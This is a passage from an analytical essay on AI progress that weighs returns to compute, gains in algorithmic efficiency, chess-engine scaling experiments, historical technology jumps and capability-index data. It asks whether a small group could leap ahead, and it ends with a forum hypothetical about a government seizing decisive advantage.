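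The larger budget added 11.8 percentage points, or about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If this rate continued, gaining the remaining 12.5 points would take about 230 times more compute and cost roughly $1 million a puzzle. ARC Prize expected the cost of a given score to fall quickly, so the actual cost would probably be lower. Still, the calculation shows how little a model that already solves most of the problems can gain from a larger budget alone.

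Gains of this kind are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same amount. We can expect this when a system can make many attempts at each problem. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of solving some problems on each try, a one-in-a-hundred chance on others, and so on. Ten attempts per problem will solve many in the first group, and about a hundred will solve a similar share of the second. If the problems are spread evenly over these levels of difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of new ones. Problems that the system has no chance of solving stay unsolved however many attempts it makes. Somebody or something must also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

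Unsolved mathematics problems are a harder test. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none.

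Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied how it worked. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five, and the compute for all attempts cost over $220,000. The initial run had cost about $20,000, so eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. The cheapest solutions to the three extra problems cost $363, $405 and $617, slightly more than the original limit. Most of the money went on the other 63 problems, which Astra attempted 172 times without solving any.

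These results suggest that repeated attempts soon bring diminishing returns, and that a somewhat larger budget can matter a great deal for a problem the model is close to solving. They don't establish a logarithmic law, because results from any two budgets would fit such a curve and Epoch AI varied several things at once. Epoch AI notes that a more systematic test could measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

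The requirement to write in Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof by another OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof used. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, and many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Astra's 172 failed attempts were therefore no guide to how soon those problems would be solved. Outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from greater spending.

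If returns to run-time compute are roughly logarithmic, a rich actor can't gain much over its rivals only by running the same model for longer. On the o3 figures, outspending a rival ten to one would add about five points to the score. A developer could gain far more with a model that starts from a higher score, as o3 did. ARC Prize notes that GPT-3 scored 0% on the same test and GPT-4o 5%, and argues that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced o3's result.

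### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the best-known critics of the idea that scale alone will produce general intelligence. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, he applauded Astra's mathematical results in 2026 but warned that they don't prove it can reason about science in general. Mathematics offers clearly right or wrong answers and endless material for practice, unlike cancer research, military strategy and most decisions in ordinary life.

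The results he was responding to were substantial. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances by the then-unreleased Astra, including solutions to three of Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine reports that many mathematicians regard such developments as a "phase transition" in what AI can do in their field. Epoch AI's test adds independent support, because the models had no published solutions to copy and no internet access. These proofs are evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange known answers.

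But the proofs don't show that scale alone was enough, because in Epoch AI's test Astra also had a computer algebra system, a library of mathematics papers and a program that checked its proofs. ARC Prize concluded from o3 that "architecture is everything" and that further progress depends on new ideas. That was a judgement, since nobody had trained a vastly larger GPT-4 for comparison. Marcus can be right about scale while systems continue to improve quickly, because developers add new methods and tools along with the chips. His objection is a problem for the strong scaling hypothesis, but much less of one for Byrnes, who also thinks a new method is necessary.

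Marcus's point about clear verdicts is harder to answer. Proving theorems in Lean is a lot like playing chess, because the rules are exact, a program can check whether an attempt has succeeded, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. AlphaZero became superhuman at board games under these conditions and learned nothing else. Language models start with broad abilities learned from text, so practice in mathematics might improve their careful reasoning in other subjects, but it might mainly improve their mathematics.

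The o3 result is a hint that training in reasoning carries over to other kinds of problem, since coloured-grid puzzles are very different from algebra. But OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version that hadn't been trained on them to compare it with. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model, one with extra mathematics and code and one without, and then test both on work that no program can mark.

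## How much can a better method get from the same hardware?

Byrnes expects somebody to reach human-level AI with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/25,000 of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. Past compute savings from better methods give some idea of how plausible that is. Researchers have measured these savings most directly in chess, and much less precisely in language models.

### Modern chess software on old computers

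In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 purpose-built chess chips. In 2020 a forum contributor known as hippke asked how much hardware that would have taken with modern software. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes hippke's experiment with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016.

A faster computer lets a chess program examine more positions in the same time. To imitate slower machines, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine. The limited versions played thousands of games against one another and against older programs. Using old speed tests, hippke then matched each limit to the year whose computers could have examined that many positions.

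On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 76% of the game points. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850. In the first experiment, Stockfish reached that level on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994. A 2021 rerun, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used Stockfish speeds that people had measured on actual old computers, and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software could have brought the result forward by about nine years. hippke estimated the largest gap in compute at 100 to 1,000 times.

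Software can make up for only so much missing hardware, though. With 17.5 million positions per move, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3,302. Halving that number lowered its rating by 14 points, and with less than 1% of the original number it was still rated 2,977. But the last halving in the experiment, from about 8,500 positions to 4,300, lowered its rating by 335 points.

The nine-year figure also depends on whether somebody in 1997 could have written the program. Stockfish's developers test each change to the code by playing thousands of quick games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of the time. The 1997 hardware may therefore have been too slow for developing a champion program, even though it could run one.

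### Old chess software on modern computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano pointed out that some software progress comes from adapting programs to faster machines. A new program may look much better than an old one on a modern computer partly because the old one was designed for slower machines. He wanted the experiment run in the other direction too, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing test.

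hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play equally well, which works out at an improvement of about 1.5 times a year. Good home computers had become about eight times as fast over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 that extra speed closed half of the rating gap.

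A much older program gained less from new hardware. Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of its day, had a rating of 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium. With about 200 times as much compute, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. hippke estimated its new rating at 2,689. The extra compute therefore accounted for only 274 of the 1,215 points separating Rebel on its old machine from Stockfish on a modern one. In a separate test on a single computer, Stockfish played about as well as Rebel while using an 800th of the time per move. That is an improvement by a factor of about 1.3 per year over roughly 25 years.

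So modern Stockfish used an old computer far better than Rebel used a modern one. That favours the second view over the first, but only for chess. The better software came from many improvements rather than one discovery. One reader of Christiano's post described chess programming as a slow accumulation of little tricks.

Other fields look similar. A 2013 survey by Grace, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), covered chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and mostly came in small steps. Grace thought these figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure problems where progress is fast. Christiano's reader suspected a different bias, that fields with long, steady records may be the ones that never had a breakthrough.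 The reader said that elsewhere a single paper, which they didn't name, had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

### How fast language models become more efficient

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and asking how much training compute a model needs to reach it each year. If that amount falls from 900 units to 300 in a year, efficiency has tripled. This is hard to estimate because developers usually change their methods and increase their compute at the same time, so researchers have to work out how much each contributed to the improvement.

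*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well models predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The paper also found that increases in compute had contributed even more to progress than better methods.

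Predicting words is only part of what people now want from a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Few models had taken the same tests, so the researchers estimated a difficulty for each test and a single ability for each model, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. They then assumed that

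ability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much a model gains from more compute and b is the quality of its method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6.

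The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to 50 times a year, mainly because k differs across the three generations. The first two imply 4 to 5 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implies about 20. If extra compute helps models only a little, better methods must have caused most of the improvement. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures only how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and about 60 on a weighted average. Its forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

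Part of the difference comes from which models the researchers chose. The leading models are usually expensive, and their developers may care more about being first than about saving compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold a year when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones. They also left out distilled models, which learn from the output of stronger models and so benefit from compute that isn't counted in their totals.

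The later estimates also count training methods that developers added after 2023. Reasoning models need less initial training but more compute for every answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used at run time instead. Readers of the MIRI post also objected that newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions or to have had training aimed at the tests, either of which would make progress look faster than it was. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued with the MIRI author about how much to trust such methods, but agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

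### Savings that appear only at large scale

All these rates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by rebuilding older language models. At 2.8 times a year, methods should have become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when the researchers trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, the innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers hadn't tested brought the total to about 76.

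Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

The saving grows with compute because the transformer's avoidable error falls faster than the LSTM's. Suppose the LSTM's avoidable error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is training compute, and the transformer's is proportional to C^(−b), with b larger than a. The transformer can then match an LSTM trained with compute C by using compute proportional to C^(a/b), so the saving is proportional to C^(1−a/b), which rises with C. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the saving roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

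They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training a notable model in 2023, and got a total compute saving of 3,360 times. The switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between text and model size accounted for 88% of this, measured in logarithms because savings multiply. The result depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less effort on finding the best way to enlarge LSTMs than transformers, which may exaggerate the gap between the two.

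*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a small-scale test published in September 2026, points to a different cause. It compares improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in training text over about the same period. Better text contributed more, although the post calls it naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. If the result for text holds, a small group is in a better position than Gundlach and colleagues suggest, because anyone can download the best public text collections.

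Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 at a scale as small as 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver in a decade. But a single gaming card can do 10^16 FLOP in about two minutes. Byrnes's ten H100s would do about twice the work of the notable 2023 training run in a few weeks, so his researchers would have enough compute to benefit from the transformer's advantage, though they would miss any savings that appear only at the scale of Grok 4.

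*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme form of scale dependence, in which better algorithms help only until their quality catches up with the available compute. A laboratory that suddenly discovered far better methods would have to wait for more chips before it could use them fully. In the usual model, ability is algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, so a tenfold better algorithm is always worth as much as ten times the chips. The real world probably lies between the two.

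### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Many people took V3's stated training cost of $5.6 million as proof that a company with a small budget could now match the largest laboratories.

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated the training cost at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The total covers the final training run, including the later stages that taught the model to handle long documents and follow instructions. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, as the report points out. It also excludes staff and the extra training that produced R1, whose cost DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Nor does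 the total include buying the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at the H100's 2023 price.

DeepSeek's V3 was still a real gain in efficiency. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word fragment, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter for each fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 on most tests, five months after Meta had released Llama 3.1.

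Even if efficiency improved 60-fold a year, five months of progress should cut the computing power needed by a factor of only about 5.5. The comparison overstates the rate of progress because Meta had not used the most efficient design available at the time, so part of the gap between the two developers already existed.

### How long until a small group can match Grok 4?

Ten H100s at peak speed could perform 10^23 FLOP in about four months. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so methods would have to become 5,000 times more efficient for the ten chips to match its result in that time. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, this would take ln(5,000)/ln(r) years.

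| Improvement per year | Years needed | Counting from Grok 4's release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.8 | spring 2033 |
| 6 times | 4.8 | spring 2030 |
| 16 times | 3.1 | summer 2028 |
| 60 times | 2.1 | summer 2027 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why some people find such numbers alarming. If the fastest rates are right, novices could train a model able to help them develop a bioweapon soon after the leading laboratories first built such a model. At the slowest rate in the table, governments would have most of a decade to prepare.

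The faster rows are the most doubtful. MIRI's data cover about two years, and nobody has seen the compute needed for one level of ability fall 5,000-fold at that speed. Gundlach and colleagues' result also suggests that progress would slow along the way. An improvement that saves a lot of compute on a run of 10^26 FLOP may save much less once the requirement has fallen to 10^24. But a group with a fixed budget can buy more compute each year as chips get cheaper, which would bring the dates forward, especially at the slower rates.

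### Steady gains and a single breakthrough

If a 5,000-fold improvement is spread over five years, large developers apply the same improvements to much bigger runs, so by the time a small group can match Grok 4, the leaders have moved far beyond it. If the improvement arrives in a single step, ten people with rented chips could have the result before anyone else knew it was possible. Byrnes's argument depends on something close to a single step, and we can't tell how likely that is from an average rate of improvement.

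The transformer comes closest to a single breakthrough in these records. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of about 77 at 2017 training budgets, and other researchers have estimated 20 to 60. Even a factor of 77 is far short of 5,000. It may also overstate the improvement seen at the time, because it compares the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, and later LSTMs may have been better.

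The scale argument can also support Byrnes's view. If a new design improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, it would save the most compute on the largest training runs. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' curves to the size of Grok 4 reduces the compute needed for the same result several thousandfold, to roughly 10^23 FLOP. I wouldn't put much weight on curves extended that far, but they make a jump of this size less implausible than the 2017 figures suggest.

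Somebody would still have to recognize that the new design is better. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even worse than the standard method. Its inventors might drop it, or they might need help from a large laboratory to test it, and that laboratory would then know about it too.

Catching up to an existing model is easier. Two years after GPT-3 appeared, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) report this claim in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and separate two effects of such savings. More people can afford any given level of performance, but everyone can also get more from their existing budget. They therefore expect the largest investors to reach most new abilities first and smaller groups to follow.

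The followers know that the result is possible and roughly what it took. They can often read about the methods, and they can train their own model on the answers of the model they are copying. A small group trying to reach general intelligence first would have none of this help. If a small training run gave poor results, the group wouldn't know whether the idea was wrong or the run was too small.

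## How large have AI's jumps been?

One way to gauge how far a new method could advance AI in a single step is to look at past savings in compute. Another is to count how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their trends, then measure AI's progress by the same rule.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. The researchers asked the public for examples of sudden progress, offered a bounty and searched the internet for graphs with abrupt rises. They collected about ninety suggestions and studied some of those they could find data for.

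They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were more than a hundred. Many came from patchy records, in which a new result can be far ahead of the best-guess trend without being very surprising. They therefore called a jump "robust" only if it clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile.

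Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a large technological jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT per unit of mass to twice that of TNT. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT per unit of mass. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump was equal to around 7,000 years of earlier progress.

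Early nuclear bombs were no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power, though. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The equivalent explosive power from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or $111,000 if we divide the cost of the whole project among the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough, and it favours TNT because the price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The leap in explosive power also required new physics and a huge budget. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before their use, and that governments were willing to spend heavily as soon as they took the idea seriously.

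The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, came about differently. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time an aeroplane could make the crossing, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts the 1919 flight 351 years ahead of that trend, although neither the speed nor the range of aeroplanes had jumped that year.

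The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, is closer to a jump that somebody paid for. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a large ship was a good idea. AI Impacts puts it about 400 years ahead of a steady trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if ship sizes were already accelerating as fast as the naval data suggest. Brunel showed that a determined builder could buy a jump in size, but the size was not worth much to the owners, who ran the ship at a loss for years. Nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

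### How common are large jumps?

About a third of the trends contained at least one robust jump of more than a hundred years' worth of progress. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar technologies, because its researchers went looking for jumps. But the figures are also biased downward, because the researchers studied some trends over short periods and could not call a jump robust if the earlier data were too poor to show a clear trend. For example, book prices seem to have dropped sharply after the printing press was invented, but they had dropped almost as much not long before, so the researchers did not count the press.

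In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the first bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article. He thought 12 had made big jumps and guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8% of the 50. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 and confirmed big jumps in only three, while Sempere had judged big jumps plausible in nearly all eight. Sempere raised his estimate to about 30% for AI, but admitted that he had not reached this figure in a principled way.

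Jumps were also more common in measures of a single product feature than in measures of how well the product served its purpose. Sixteen of AI Impacts' trends tracked one feature, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and these contained two jumps, neither of more than a hundred years of progress. This fits the economic argument that people work hardest on improvements that customers will pay for. It also suggests that AI is more likely to jump on a particular test than in its overall usefulness.

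Only two of the trends, chess ratings and error rates in an image-recognition contest, concerned AI. Neither had a ten-year jump, and the contest had only two years of earlier results.

### The jump from reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score for general ability. It uses the approach Ho and colleagues used to compare models that had taken different tests. They hoped it would also detect sudden accelerations. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows selected record-holders from an Epoch AI list, with each one's gain over the previous record.

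| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

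From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record score rose by about 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. o1-preview scored 135.8, a gain of 5.8 points, or 1.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the twelve weeks leaves a jump of about 1.7 years. o1-mini's slightly higher score gives two years. A ten-year jump would have required a score of about 161, which no model in the table reached until April 2026.

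The result depends heavily on where the earlier trend starts. The record hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose quickly in the spring of 2024. Measured from Claude 3 Opus instead, the trend was already rising by more than 11 points a year, which puts o1-preview only about three months ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* uses data back to December 2021 and finds a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024, which would put o1-preview about six months ahead. The gain could also be from about 2 to 9 points, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-preview's score runs from 132.2 to 139.3.

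The main cause was the new training method behind these models, not a much larger training run. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with much more compute than GPT-4, but it scored only 137.6 in February 2025, five points less than o1 had two months earlier. Hardware still contributed, because reasoning models use more run-time compute for each answer.

o1 followed in December 2024 with another gain of six points. Under AI Impacts' rules, one jump does not establish a new trend, but two in a row do. Even if we treat the two releases as a single event, the record rose by 12.7 points in six months and was about 3.7 years ahead of the trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

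After o1, the record rose faster overall, but in smaller steps. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The largest single gain between o1 and Fable 5 was GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.2 points, which put it only about a month ahead of that trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to 166 by September 2026, two points above Claude Fable 5.1.

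Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had since taken the lead on the ECI. Epoch AI had changed the index's statistical method earlier that month, so their scores may not be directly comparable with the older ones. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra and second to Fable 5.2. Those points use a different scale, so they can't be converted into years of ECI progress.

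Reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump and faster progress afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, including the ECI, two separate straight lines gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Grace saw the same pattern in older technologies. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one change came with a jump. She warned that this was a quick observation and that somebody should check it.

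The AI result calls for caution. Several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well, and the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The three measures that did speed up lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The timing also fits slightly poorly, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

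### Why test scores leap

Scores on individual tests have risen far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize reports that the best model scored 0.5% at first, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Those figures suggest that AI went from almost no ability to most of a person's in six months.

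Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows a similar rise. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. Latent Space gives GPT-6 Astra's score 14 months later as 97.6%. But between those two scores, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Some of the rise may come from the corrections, because a model can't get full marks on a test with wrong answers in its key.

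A steady increase in ability can produce this pattern. Epoch AI models the chance that a system answers a question correctly as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates weak systems from strong ones. On a graph, p follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while the question is far too hard, rises quickly when ability and difficulty are close, and flattens near 100%.

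Two results from Epoch AI show how steep the rise can be. On one FrontierMath set, a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 scored 8%, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 scored 19%. Three points of general ability more than doubled the score. Suppose the curve through those two results holds for other models, and that ability rises by exactly 7 points every six months. The scores would then be:

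| Months elapsed | ECI | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132.6 | 1% |
| 6 | 139.6 | 10% |
| 12 | 146.6 | 50% |
| 18 | 153.6 | 90% |
| 24 | 160.6 | 99% |

In this example, the score rises from 10% to 90% in a year even though ability never grows any faster. Someone who saw only the first two results might wrongly expect another nine-point gain. The transatlantic speed record jumped in a similar way, because aeroplanes had improved for years before they affected it. The success rate on the invented 20-step tasks also followed this pattern.

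If Tier 4's curve is about as steep as this one, going from 5% to 97.6% requires an increase of about 21 ECI points. The record rose by about 18 points over those 14 months, so steady progress can account for most of the jump. The comparison is slightly circular because FrontierMath results are some of the scores used to calculate the index.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain with one curve. The three models that scored 0.5%, 30.2% and 62.7% have ECI scores of about 155, 162 and 166, so the whole increase came with a rise of about 11 points. But the first step requires a steeper curve than the second. Developers may have aimed their training at this kind of task once the test was public, and the software around the model also made a large difference. The 62.7% came from a standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. With a setup that used OpenAI's own features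 to manage the model's working memory, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure. Comparing that figure with the 0.5% from March would count a change of software as progress in the model.

An almost perfect score is also weak evidence of how well a model does work outside the test. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's tasks. None of them, including the two ranked highest on the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

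### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has no maximum, so it shouldn't level off the way a percentage score does as models approach 100%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. It estimates that the record had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 took about 164 days, as that rate predicts. The next increase, to Claude Opus 4.5, was slower than the trend. METR later corrected a modelling choice, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. These figures show nothing close to a jump of even one year.

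The measure becomes much less useful for stronger models. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Sixteen hours is three times Opus 4.5's horizon and close to what the trend predicted, but because it is only a minimum, a model far ahead of the trend could have received the same estimate.

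Epoch AI finds that progress on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024, soon after the first reasoning models came out. That is less than half the acceleration Epoch finds in the ECI.

### What the record can rule out

AI's largest jump on the ECI therefore equaled between three months and two years of earlier progress, or almost four years if we count o1-preview and o1 together. None of the starting points we considered produces a ten-year jump.

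But a few years of smooth progress are only weak evidence that AI is unlikely to make a large jump. In the technology trends AI Impacts studied, about 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Epoch AI's list contains 17 new records between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. If each had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of seeing none would be 79%. So AI's record would probably look much the same even if AI were as prone to large jumps as the other technologies. Explosives improved slowly for a thousand years, with no hint of the jump that nuclear weapons would bring in 1945.

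Even an enormous purchase might not meet the ten-year standard AI Impacts uses to record a jump. In a 2020 discussion of Sempere's essay, one reader imagined a secret $1 trillion AI project at a time when the largest project cost about $100 million. Spending was growing so quickly that the reader estimated this ten-thousandfold increase was equal to slightly under four years of growth. Training compute has more recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold increase in compute would equal about 5.7 years of growth.

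For the same reason, a two-year jump would be much larger now than in 2024. At 14 points a year, it would add 28 points to the ECI, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Another reader of Sempere's essay thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was nearly useless for judging risk, because a few specialists may watch a number rise smoothly while everyone else is taken by surprise. As an example, the reader asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

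## Could one actor buy a lead and keep it?

Even if a jump in AI capability surprised everyone, it might not give any one actor decisive power, because rivals might repeat it before the leader had gained much. One hypothetical story in the 2021 forum thread, however, describes how a lead of a few weeks could be enough.

The story starts with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, which used more compute than any earlier program and still fell short of expert players. A lone researcher then trains a fictional successor, BetaStar, on a single chip in under a month. It beats the world's best player while making half as many moves a minute. BetaStar combines a transformer with the kind of look-ahead search that Deep Blue used for chess. Transformers already handle text, images and sound, so experts immediately see that the method will also work for controlling robots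 and trading shares.

Companies and governments race to build bigger versions. OpenAI announces one with the intelligence of a five-year-old, and a week later Google announces one that matches a PhD student. The US National Security Agency doesn't disclose how intelligent its version is, but the president announces the destruction of every supercomputer and nuclear weapon in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and a few weeks later every American starts receiving $10,000 a month.

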